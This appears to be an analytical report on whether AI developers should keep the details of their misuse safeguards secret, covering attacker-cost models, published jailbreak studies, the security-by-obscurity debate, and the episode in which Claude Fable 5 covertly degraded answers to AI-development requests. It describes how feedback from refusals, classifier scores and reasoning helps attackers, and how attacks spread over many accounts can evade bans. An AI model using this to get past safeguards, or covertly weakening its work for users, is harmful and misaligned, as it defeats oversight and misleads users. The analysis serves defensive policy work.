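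Identity checks have the opposite effect, because they make each new account harder to get. If a replacement costs $500, the uninformed attacker pays about $100,000 and the informed one about $5,000. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice attacker as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. In this example, that novice could afford the attack against secrecy alone ($4,005) or identity checks alone (about $5,000), but not against both together (about $100,000).

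Averages hide how much depends on the attacker's persistence. The same two success rates give these chances of getting at least one request through:

| Accounts the attacker will use up | Attempts | Chance of success at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of success at 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 99% | nearly 100% |

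Secrecy makes the most difference to someone who will use up 20 accounts, and almost none to an intelligence agency that will use up 1,000. Someone who risks a single account will probably fail either way. But if 10,000 people each risked one account, about 50 would succeed without knowing how the safeguard works, and about 950 would succeed if they knew. The second figure assumes that they would all know how to use the information, which most casual attackers wouldn't.

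Clymer and colleagues give a more formal version, in which safeguards matter because they use up time. Suppose that a person would put *Q* harmful requests a day to a model without safeguards, and that evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra time *E*(*r*). Then

p_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

which means that the attacker reaches the same chance of causing harm, only later. A disclosure that helps him makes *E*(*r*) smaller. To estimate it, Clymer and colleagues propose timing a red team whose accounts stay open, then adding the time that each ban would have cost. They combine the result with a guess at how long different attackers would persist, and call the whole thing a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

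### Which assumptions drive the result

The twentyfold improvement in the success rate is invented, and the savings depend directly on it. If knowing how the safeguard works only doubled the success rate, the attacker would need 100 accounts instead of 200.

The price of an account matters just as much. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers against repeated probing, notes that an attacker with several accounts can evade defences that watch each account separately. If a criminal can buy stolen accounts for 50 cents each, secrecy costs him about $100 rather than $4,000.

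Attempts in the model are also independent of each other, but a real attacker may learn from a few hundred refusals much of what he would have learned from a leaked document. In that case, the informed attacker's advantage is largest at the start and shrinks as the search goes on.

If an attacker finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, others can use it without repeating the work. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of such a jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable limit, because a novice needs a long time to do large-scale harm even with the model's help. A developer who repaired the safeguard or restricted access within a month would be in time, but a month would be far too slow for attacks that take only days, such as some cyberattacks.

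### What each kind of information could save

A developer's policy usually has a public version that gives broad categories and an internal version that gives exact cases. The bookshop's website may say that its chatbot never reveals endings, while the staff version adds that Shakespeare's plays don't count. A customer who has read the staff version won't waste attempts on *Hamlet* and can look for other questions near the boundary between what the policy allows and forbids.

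But attackers can also infer a policy from a system's responses, because every refusal reveals a little of it. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) used responses alone to build imitations of the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They report matching the original rules at a rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in fees. If that holds generally, hiding a broad policy only makes an attacker spend about $85 and do some skilled work. However, they measured how faithful the imitations were, and an attack that works on a faithful imitation may still fail on the original.

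An attacker who knows the training method can tell which disguises the developer prepared for. If the bookshop announces that it translated its training examples into 20 languages, a customer can skip those languages and start with others. The training examples would be more useful to him, because he could train his own copy of the filter on them and practise attacks without the bookshop seeing.

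An attacker can succeed with even a poor copy of a safeguard. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) prepared attacks on a stand-in built from a different company's model with much simpler instructions. They then got 33% of a set of clearly harmful requests through their target system. Each request took only 40 tries on the target, so the imaginary developer who closes accounts after 50 blocked requests might never have closed one. However, the researchers chose the best candidate attacks by checking them against parts of the target, which a real attacker might not be able to do. They recommend training filters on private data or starting from a private model, so that public stand-ins resemble the filters less. They didn't test how well an attack would carry over from a copy trained on the real data.

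Knowing a classifier's general design, such as whether it judges answers without seeing the questions, helps an attacker guess what it misses. Having the weights helps far more, because the attacker can then score unlimited inputs on his own computer without producing a log entry. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), an attacker who had the weights of a backup classifier from the same family as the main one got past both on 11 of 20 prompts, though this is a tiny sample. A developer could try to limit what attackers know by regularly replacing the hidden backup, but the paper describes this idea as untested.

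Knowing a threshold probably saves an attacker very little work by itself. Suppose the bookshop's filter blocks any request that scores above 0.7. Knowing this doesn't help a customer who can see only refusals. If the chatbot also shows her scores, she can tell that a change from 0.95 to 0.8 is progress, although both requests failed. The threshold only adds how far she still has to go. Anthropic gave testers access to live scores for this reason. AI security research rarely separates knowledge of the threshold from access to scores. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), for instance, gives its attacker the detection thresholds together with the model's weights and nearly everything else about the defence.

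Knowing which layer blocked a request can save an attacker many attempts. Suppose two filters each let through one disguised request in 100, and their errors are unrelated, so only one request in 10,000 gets past both. If all refusals look alike, the attacker needs about 10,000 attempts. If each refusal identifies the filter responsible, and the attacker can keep what worked on one filter while working on the other, he needs about 100 attempts for each, or 200 in total. At 50 attempts per account, he needs four accounts instead of 200.

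McKenzie and colleagues got 71% of harmful requests through their target when they could see which layer had refused, compared with 33% for an attack prepared on a stand-in. This comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing which layer refused, because the stronger attack was also tuned on the target itself and used 507 hours on a high-end GPU, against 15 for the weaker one. They report that Claude Opus 4's API showed users which layer had blocked a request, and that outsiders could infer this for GPT-5. They advise developers to make all refusals look alike.

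Reasoning models can reveal even more, because they write out intermediate steps before answering. If users can read those steps, they may learn what triggered a refusal. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) warns that attackers can exploit refusal criteria revealed this way, and the survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also treats exposed reasoning as an additional weakness.

An attack that Kuo and colleagues published in 2025 exploited models' safety reasoning and cut refusals from 98% to below 2%, according to *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that has since been updated. The models included OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are all old by now. The figure compares the whole attack with no attack, so it doesn't show how much seeing the reasoning helped. Measuring that would require running the same attack with the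 reasoning hidden.

### Attacks designed for one defence

The broadest evidence on attackers who know their target comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of the 12.

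The researchers knew how nearly all of the defences worked, but the results don't show how much effort that knowledge saved. They wanted to learn whether the defences could be broken at all, and they spent far more effort than went into the original tests and deliberately set no tight limit on computing. One of the detectors, Google's Model Armor, was proprietary and still failed more than 90% of the time, although the attackers did receive its confidence scores in that test.

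Nasr and colleagues compared attacks made with and without inside knowledge of one defence, MELON, which relies partly on a hidden instruction to protect against prompt injection. The attack succeeded in 76% of cases without explicit knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge of the published paper and its implementation. That knowledge cut the share of cases in which MELON held from 24% to 5%.

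That result is difficult to apply to a commercial filter. The percentages measure the researchers' success by the end of a search, so they don't show how many attempts the knowledge saved. MELON was also weak enough that an uninformed attacker succeeded most of the time, which left little room for improvement. Against a filter that stops all but one attempt in 10,000, similar knowledge could help much more, or hardly at all if the filter's remaining errors are unrelated to its design.

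Nasr and colleagues held a red-teaming contest with more than 500 participants. Working with limited information, the participants collectively broke every defence they tried.

### When the attacker has the weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets nearly everything that a developer of a closed model could hide. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes this attacker as able to run the model locally, change any part of it and train it further. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that further training can overwrite the safety training. The attacker therefore doesn't have to search for a jailbreak, because they can remove the model's tendency to refuse and then ask it anything.

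An attacker who can download the model has no account for the developer to close. He needs computing power and expertise to undo the safety training once, rather than new effort for each attempt, and nearly every request then succeeds. Hiding the details of the safety training would protect very little, because he doesn't need to understand the training to undo it. A company that hosts the model can still put secret filters around its own service, but an attacker can avoid them by downloading the model.

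The gap between open and closed models also gives a rough check on the invented numbers above. If having the weights makes an attack only about 15 times easier, as Davies found, a twentyfold gain from reading one document looks too large. The comparison is loose because Davies measured experts' working time, and the developers of open models may have invested less in safeguards.

Open models also limit how much secrecy about safeguards can protect closed ones. Breaking a closed model gives an attacker no extra capability if an open model already offers the same help. Secrecy is therefore most useful while the closed model is ahead of open ones, and the leading open models have recently been only months behind.

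### Attacks that need only a pass or a block

Attackers can break a strong filter without inside information, so keeping that information secret is not enough to stop them. CNAS explains that closed models had been difficult to jailbreak partly because attackers couldn't use the models' internal parameters to refine their attempts. But Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack from UK AISI, beat both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 by observing only whether each request got through.

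The attack needed 660,000 requests against Anthropic's system, which cost about $330, and 800,000 against OpenAI's, which cost about $210. It ran on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. If a developer had blocked half of the 660,000 requests and closed an account after every 50 blocks, the attacker would have used up 6,600 accounts. At $20 each, these would have cost $132,000, or 400 times as much as the requests. The difference comes from enforcement, because the classifier is equally secret in both cases.

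Expertise was another obstacle. UK AISI needed months to develop the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute has withheld some details to keep the attack from spreading, so it evidently thinks this kind of secrecy still slows attackers down.

OpenAI had a similar experience with the UK testers. By the end of that work, developing a universal attack on its full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably detect an ordinary user who tried this, and that the company would eventually ban the account. Bans might not stop an attacker who spreads the work over thousands of accounts, so UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across all traffic.

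These results don't refute the argument for secrecy, which in its strongest form is only that secrecy makes attacks take more time and effort. The argument is much weaker where the developer rarely closes attackers' accounts or attackers can easily replace them. The extra time protects people only if the developer uses it to find and fix the weakness.

### Which disclosures have a measured cost

The evidence is strongest against disclosures that give attackers feedback on their own attempts. These include classifier weights, live scores, refusals that identify the responsible layer, and visible reasoning about safety. Attackers can use each of these to learn more from a failed attempt than the fact that it failed. None of the experiments isolates the size of the effect, but the results and the arithmetic both suggest that such feedback helps attackers, so developers have good reason to treat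 all four disclosures as harmful.

There is little direct evidence on what an attacker gains from a fixed description of a safeguard. Of the cases here, only MELON has a direct comparison, and it covers disclosure of a complete paper and implementation. The studies described here don't separately measure what an attacker gains from a published policy, an outline of the training method or a threshold. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence that rewrites users' prompts, distinguishes attackers who know that a defence is active from those who don't, but tests only those who don't.

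A developer could measure the gain by randomly splitting red-teamers into two groups and giving one group the document in question. Against Anthropic's system of January 2026, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If the document made them 20 times as successful, two groups making that many attempts each would find about one and 20 vulnerabilities, an obvious difference. If it made them only 25% more successful, each group would need roughly 60 million attempts to detect the difference reliably, more than ten times as many as in Gray Swan's whole November contest. An ordinary contest could therefore rule out a very large gain for attackers, but not a small one.

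## Does the case against security by obscurity apply to language models?

Researchers have hardly ever measured how much a secret design slows attackers, so people who argue about disclosure mostly draw on older kinds of security, usually computer security. Specialists in that field disparage reliance on a hidden design as "security by obscurity", but they developed that view for ciphers and ordinary software, which differ from language models in several ways.

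### The lock and the key

A burglar can buy the same lock you have on your front door, take it apart and learn exactly how it works, but he still can't open your door without your key. If he steals the key, you can replace the cylinder for a few dollars, and the manufacturer doesn't have to redesign the lock. If the lock were safe only because nobody understood it, however, a burglar who took one apart would put every house that used it at risk.

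Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor of German in Paris, applied this idea to military ciphers in 1883. He required that a cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Both men assumed that the key stays secret. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore allows a public design only if the secret part is small and easy to change.

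A short secret can be very hard to guess. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years, and in a good cipher a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't oblige anyone to publish a design. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's articles online, points out that designers only have to treat the method as public while creating it. A developer could build a safeguard assuming that attackers will read everything about it, and still keep the details private.

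### Why security researchers came to prefer openness

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI researchers can learn from the security community's long debate over secrecy. They concede that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, but they argue that people who rely mainly on secrecy feel safer than they are. They also argue that secrecy makes designs worse over time, because fewer people look for the flaws and other designers repeat them.

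Encryption standards show how openness can help. NIST chooses them through competitions in which designers must publish a full description of each candidate, and anyone may attack it. Researchers broke SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, while NIST was still considering it.

Hall and colleagues' longer example is anonymisation. Around 2000, companies and public bodies released sensitive data after removing people's names, and some experts doubted that this was safe. Little changed until researchers published working attacks that identified people in data from AOL, Netflix and population registers. Organisations then became more careful, and researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what published statistics reveal about any one person. Nobody achieved perfect anonymisation, but the published attacks were useful because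 people learned not to rely on it. People who rely on a model being perfectly robust could learn the same lesson from published jailbreaks.

Openness has drawbacks in ordinary software too. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. This is one reason most security researchers now report flaws privately before publishing them.

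That study is about publishing flaws, whereas Kerckhoffs wrote about designs, and an argument for publishing one doesn't automatically support publishing the other. The bookshop discloses a design if it announces that it trained its filter in 20 languages, while a customer who posts that the filter fails in Breton discloses a flaw, which readers can exploit immediately.

For AI, Hall and colleagues recommend that developers invite outside scrutiny, set up clear procedures that protect people who report problems, and state exactly which threats their systems don't cover. They don't ask developers to publish every detail. They also describe a problem for which they know of no good parallel in security research. Many AI systems optimise a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and people who know the measure can game it. If the bookshop reveals that its filter compares each answer with the wording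 of the last chapter, a customer can get around it by asking for the ending as a limerick. Disclosure therefore weakens this filter in a way that it wouldn't weaken a sound cipher.

### Swire on when disclosure helps defenders

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime poster warned that loose lips sink ships. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a synopsis of his 2004 article of that name, Swire reconciled them by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The two answers give four cases:

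| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army gains almost nothing by publishing a map of its booby traps. When an open-source project publishes its code, strangers find and repair the mistakes, so the project gains a great deal. Information shared between agencies such as the FBI and the CIA can greatly help both defenders and attackers, so the holder tells some people and not others. Disclosing information already in the public domain changes little for either side.

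*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the theory, explains what determines how much disclosure helps attackers. Swire imagines a pit covered with leaves. It works well against the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall in will walk round it, and so will everyone they tell. Hiding a defence is therefore useful when attackers get only one try, learn little from it and can't pass on what they learned. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption all face easy, repeated attacks by people who share their results, so hidden traps do little to protect these systems.

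Swire also describes two ways a defender can keep a secret useful. A hidden camera doesn't reveal itself when it works, so it can stay undiscovered through many attacks. And a defender who keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones can make every attack resemble a first attack.

Swire admitted in an exchange with the security specialist Adam Shostack that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. Shostack (2004) had suggested that attackers need only enough information to start from, not the best information, since they can keep trying until something works. Swire answered that, if so, there is less reason to withhold information from them.

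In Swire's account, disclosure helps defenders most when many unconnected people need the information and nobody can tell them without also telling the attackers. It helps least when defenders can identify one another and a commander can order the repair.

A language model that runs on its developer's servers fits both of Swire's opposing cases. Attackers can probe it easily and repeatedly, as they can a firewall, which makes secrecy less useful. But publicity is also less useful, because one company controls the model and can order a repair, as an army can.

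### Shevlane and Dafoe on why AI may differ

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) objected that arguments about software flaws might not hold for AI research.

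They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, and whether they could use it. Publication helps most in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", where attackers are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. They ask the same two questions about defenders, and also how many extra people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

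The answers to these questions are favorable for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. The answers are unfavorable for master-key locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to make a building's master key from one ordinary office key and access to a lock. Schneier (2003) wrote in *Internet Shield* that locksmiths had known of the weakness for more than a century without telling the public. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and the change would have had to be made building by building.

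Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse resembles the lock problem, because it exploits the way people live. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which programmers can't patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

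Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly writing about research that gives attackers new abilities, whereas a safeguard's design is defensive. But one of their factors, "transferability", covers defensive knowledge that attackers can also use. Their example is Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. When its makers used their detector to screen Grover's articles, the ones that passed were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was then trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to release such detectors.

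### The two accounts applied to a training method

Suppose a developer has trained a classifier from a constitution, as Anthropic did, and is deciding whether to publish the method. It would publish the list of permitted and restricted subjects and an outline of the ways requests were disguised in the training data, but not the training examples or the classifier's weights.

| Question | Asked by | Answer for the training method |
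|---|---|---|
| Can attackers try repeatedly, learn and share? | Swire | Yes, unless the developer closes accounts and new ones are hard to get |
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Shevlane and Dafoe | Much of the list, by probing; the range of disguises only in part |
| Could they use it? | Shevlane and Dafoe | Skilled attackers could skip disguises that the training covered; most amateurs would gain little |
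| Who else needs it? | Swire | Other developers building filters, and researchers looking for gaps |
| Would those people have it anyway? | Shevlane and Dafoe | Large companies probably; small ones perhaps not |
| Is there a repair, and who installs it? | Both | Usually a partial one, which the developer can install alone |

The method probably fits Swire's open source category. Attackers can discover much of it by probing the filter, so publishing it mainly helps other developers, who can't protect their own models by probing somebody else's. If the developer closes accounts quickly and checks identities, probing becomes harder and publication helps attackers more. The method is then closer to Swire's information sharing category, and the developer should tell other developers and chosen testers but not the public.

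Shevlane and Dafoe's questions lead to much the same conclusion, but they focus on the attackers who gain most from publication, those who can exploit a gap in the training but couldn't run a long automated search for one. Publication looks worse if there are many of these attackers and few small developers who need the method.

The training examples are a harder case because they would help other developers more than an outline would, but an attacker could use them to build a copy of the filter and practise on it. Swire calls disclosure that helps both sides in this way information sharing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, therefore propose that an independent body should host datasets for training classifiers and share them securely between companies.

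Neither account gives the size of any of these effects. Two people can fill in the table honestly and reach opposite conclusions if one thinks an outline saves skilled attackers weeks and the other thinks it saves them an hour.

### Does a model have a key, or a proof?

A jailbreaker needs only one of the many inputs that a model's safeguards wrongly let through. He doesn't have to discover the weights, which are the obvious candidate for a key because they are secret and everything depends on them. A filter is therefore like a lock that thousands of different keys can open, none of them known to the locksmith. An attacker may also be able to tell when he is getting close, since Boundary Point Jailbreaking builds on many small differences in what a filter blocks. Retraining the filter costs far more than changing a lock, and some of the inputs that got through before may still do so.

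Some parts of the service around the model do have keys, so Kerckhoffs's principle applies to them. For example, a company can publish how its log-in system works as long as passwords stay secret. A developer could also try to create a changeable secret by regularly replacing a hidden filter, like Swire's defender with his pits, though this is still untested.

Swire considered what would happen if encryption lost its strength. The widely used RSA system is safe only while nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. If mathematicians learned to do so, he wrote in a footnote, hiding and deception would become more important, because of "the lack of any fundamentally strong algorithm". Developers of language models have never had such an algorithm to protect their models. Swire's point therefore gives defenders of secrecy a better argument than the analogy with armies, and it comes from the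 literature that their critics cite.

The critics can answer that encryption is less certain to be secure than outsiders suppose. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a system would require solving some mathematical problem, but they usually can't prove that the problem is hard. SIKE was broken because an assumption of this kind was wrong. Still, cryptographers can state the assumption, and others can attack it directly. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "harmful answer", so nobody can prove that a filter blocks all of them, and developers instead report how long people tried to get past the filter and failed.

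No one can prove that a typical web browser is secure either, yet security researchers came to favour openness for browsers as well as ciphers. Their case depends on whether finding flaws leads to repairs, not on proof of security. Whether it does for language models is the most disputed part of the comparison.

### Does one jailbreak lead to a general fix?

Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote this explanation and object that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he has seen fixes firsthand but also has an interest in developers taking reports seriously.

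Some evidence supports the objection. A developer can train a filter on many machine-written variations of one reported jailbreak, and Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 stops the technique in the Amazon report almost every time. Changing a safeguard's design can have a broader effect. Anthropic's exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the question, seems to have made serious flaws rarer, though the counts are small.

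Google's view also has support. OpenAI dealt with the specific attacks the UK institute found in GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, yet the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. Developers can block a known technique, and sometimes similar ones, within weeks. Nobody knows how to stop new techniques from appearing, which may be the problem Google has in mind. But that is a poor reason to reject reports of known ones. Software companies still fix the bugs people report, even though there are always more to find.

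The larger difference is that a software patch usually takes nothing away from users, whereas repairing a model's safeguards can block more harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier does in ordinary coding. If each repair wrongly blocked another 0.02% of harmless requests, with no overlap, fifty repairs would block another 1%, or about 100,000 requests on a day with 10 million. A developer can undo some of this by retraining on the harmless requests it blocked, but it can't assume that every repair will leave users unaffected.

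### How quickly can a fix reach everyone?

Developers can deploy a fix to a hosted model faster than to most software, because they change the filter on their own servers and every customer gets the new version on the next request. Training the filter and checking whether it also blocks harmless requests takes longer.

Fast central repair also removes one of the old reasons for disclosing flaws. Swire observed that a software company can't ask millions of users to install a patch without alerting hackers to the flaw. The developer of a hosted model can repair it without telling users, so it is at least feasible to keep a particular jailbreak secret until the repair is in place.

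However, some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that confidentiality agreements can leave researchers unsure whether they may warn the other companies. Jailbreaks are even harder to deal with in open-weight models. Like the makers of master-key locks, the developers can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies that people already have.

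### Do outside readers find what the developer missed?

Outsiders do find flaws, as Nasr and colleagues did when they tested 12 defences. Most of these defences were first reported to have near-zero attack success rates, and other companies might have gone on trusting those figures if every designer had kept the details secret.

But reading a description of a filter is much less informative than reading a program. A programmer can sometimes point to the line of code that contains a mistake, whereas a learned filter consists of millions or billions of numbers, none of which is the mistake by itself. Readers of the design can notice that a filter never sees the question, or that its training covered few languages. To find most other errors, they have to attack the running system, and Hall and colleagues note that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage this. Publishing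 the design while banning the tests would give attackers, who ignore the terms, an advantage over honest researchers.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that the developer may show the design to selected testers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the American and British government institutes. This provides part of the benefit of publishing it, but reaches far fewer people, and the company chooses them. Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society, and an AI company's commercial reasons for secrecy are hard to separate from its security reasons.

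### Secrecy as an extra layer

Most developers who withhold details also use filters, account bans and outside testing, so they can fairly object that "security by obscurity" doesn't describe them. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, defends secrecy when it is combined with other measures, arguing that it makes attacks more work and that attackers who have to probe for missing information are more likely to be detected. Hall and colleagues also distinguish secrecy as the main protection from secrecy as one measure among many, and criticise the former. But Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, argues that secrecy usually contributes only to a false sense of security.

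Whether Schneier is right about a particular developer depends on what would happen if the design leaked. In the cost model's invented example, a leak raises an attacker's success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 500. Secrecy is an extra layer if the developer's account bans and identity checks would keep the risk acceptable even at one in 500. If the developer could accept only the lower rate, the whole defence depends on secrecy, whatever other measures are in place. Relying on secrecy for long would then be dangerous, because employees change jobs and attackers keep probing. Even a 5% chance of a leak each year adds up to 23% over five years.

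A developer can test whether its safeguards depend on secrecy by giving red-teamers the full design and seeing whether the safeguards still work tolerably well. This is Kerckhoffs's principle as Petitcolas reads it, and it doesn't require publication. If the safeguards pass, the developer loses less by publishing the design.

Monitoring done after a conversation probably stays secret longer than other safeguards. An attacker learns something about a live filter from every refusal. A log search is more like Swire's hidden camera, since the attacker may see nothing until the developer closes his account, and even then he may not know which requests led to the closure.

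## Should users be told when a safeguard has changed their answer?

Attackers learn something from every refusal, so a developer has a reason to hide refusals as well as the safeguard's design. Anthropic did this with one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, but stopped within two days, after AI researchers accused the company of secretly sabotaging their work.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

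Fable 5 came out on 9 June with a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card described visible safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). All three sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notified the user.

On page 13, the card described an additional safeguard against requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as work on the systems that train very large models or on the design of AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording: "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, but less effectively.

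The card gave three examples of how Anthropic might do this. Prompt modification changes the request before the model reads it. Steering vectors shift the model's internal activations while it writes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small number of weights so the model behaves differently on the chosen requests. The passage gave no figure for how much worse the answers would be.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still have been large. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to about 30% of their requests, or 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1% of all traffic.

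The card gave two reasons. Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development, and especially about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service also forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical safeguard would also restrict people who ignored those terms. A spokesperson later cited national security, saying the company didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States in AI chips and the software that runs them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

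### Withholding help and hiding it

Critics objected that Anthropic was withholding its best model's help from AI researchers, and that it was doing so secretly. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the release, separates these two complaints.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, was mainly concerned with the withholding. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes his argument that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities slows science. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that safety research often closely resembles capabilities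 research, so a filter aimed at capabilities research would probably catch some safety research too. These objections apply just as much when users are told about the safeguard.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objected most strongly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic had the right to use the visible cyber and biology filters, although they could frustrate users. He asked why it hadn't built the same kind of filter for AI research. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI".

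Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. He said that "secret sabotage" gave new credibility to people who think AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies. A company that weakens its rivals' tools for safety looks much like one that does so for profit, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell the difference.

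Anthropic's launch announcement made matters worse. It listed the three visible safeguards and promised to tell users whenever one of them acted, but it left out the hidden one. Anyone who read only the announcement would naturally have assumed that an answer without a notice came from Fable 5 at full strength.

### The reversal

Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that requests flagged as frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like other flagged requests. It revised the system card on 11 June. The company said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

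Anthropic wrote that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that making them robust takes time (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It said it could release the model sooner with a hidden safeguard, which could target a narrower set of requests with very few false positives. Now that the safeguard was visible, it expected to block more harmless requests until it had improved the classifiers.

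This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Suppose a filter blocks only the most worrying requests and notifies the user each time. An attacker can keep rewording his request until the notices stop, and he won't have to change it much. The developer therefore needs a wider safety margin.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the reasoning but not the hidden safeguard. He supposes that a visible filter would switch 0.3% of requests to Opus 4.8, ten times the 0.03% whose answers the hidden safeguard would weaken. He would still choose the visible filter, because with a hidden one, far more than 0.03% of users would suspect sabotage whenever an answer looked strange. The tenfold increase is only an illustration, and Anthropic's announcement gave no estimate.

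The reversal ended the secrecy, but Anthropic still withheld some answers. Willison welcomed the change and said it would be "a whole lot better" to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert credited Anthropic with quickly addressing one of his main concerns but said the change didn't fully repair the broken trust.

### What an attacker learns from a notice

If users are told when a safeguard has acted, an attacker learns at once whether an attempt has failed, which is the only feedback that UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking needs. If the developer weakens answers without telling users, instead of blocking them, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answers whether the safeguard has acted.

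Suppose that Fable 5 completes a certain coding task 80% of the time at full strength and 50% when the safeguard weakens it. An attacker would need about 25 tries to tell which version he had, with a 5% chance of mistaking either version for the other. With a notice, he would know after one try. If each request in UK AISI's search had taken 25 tries, the search would have grown from 660,000 requests to 16.5 million, and its cost from about $330 to $8,250. The real cost would probably be higher, because the attacker would have to pay for complete answers and check them.

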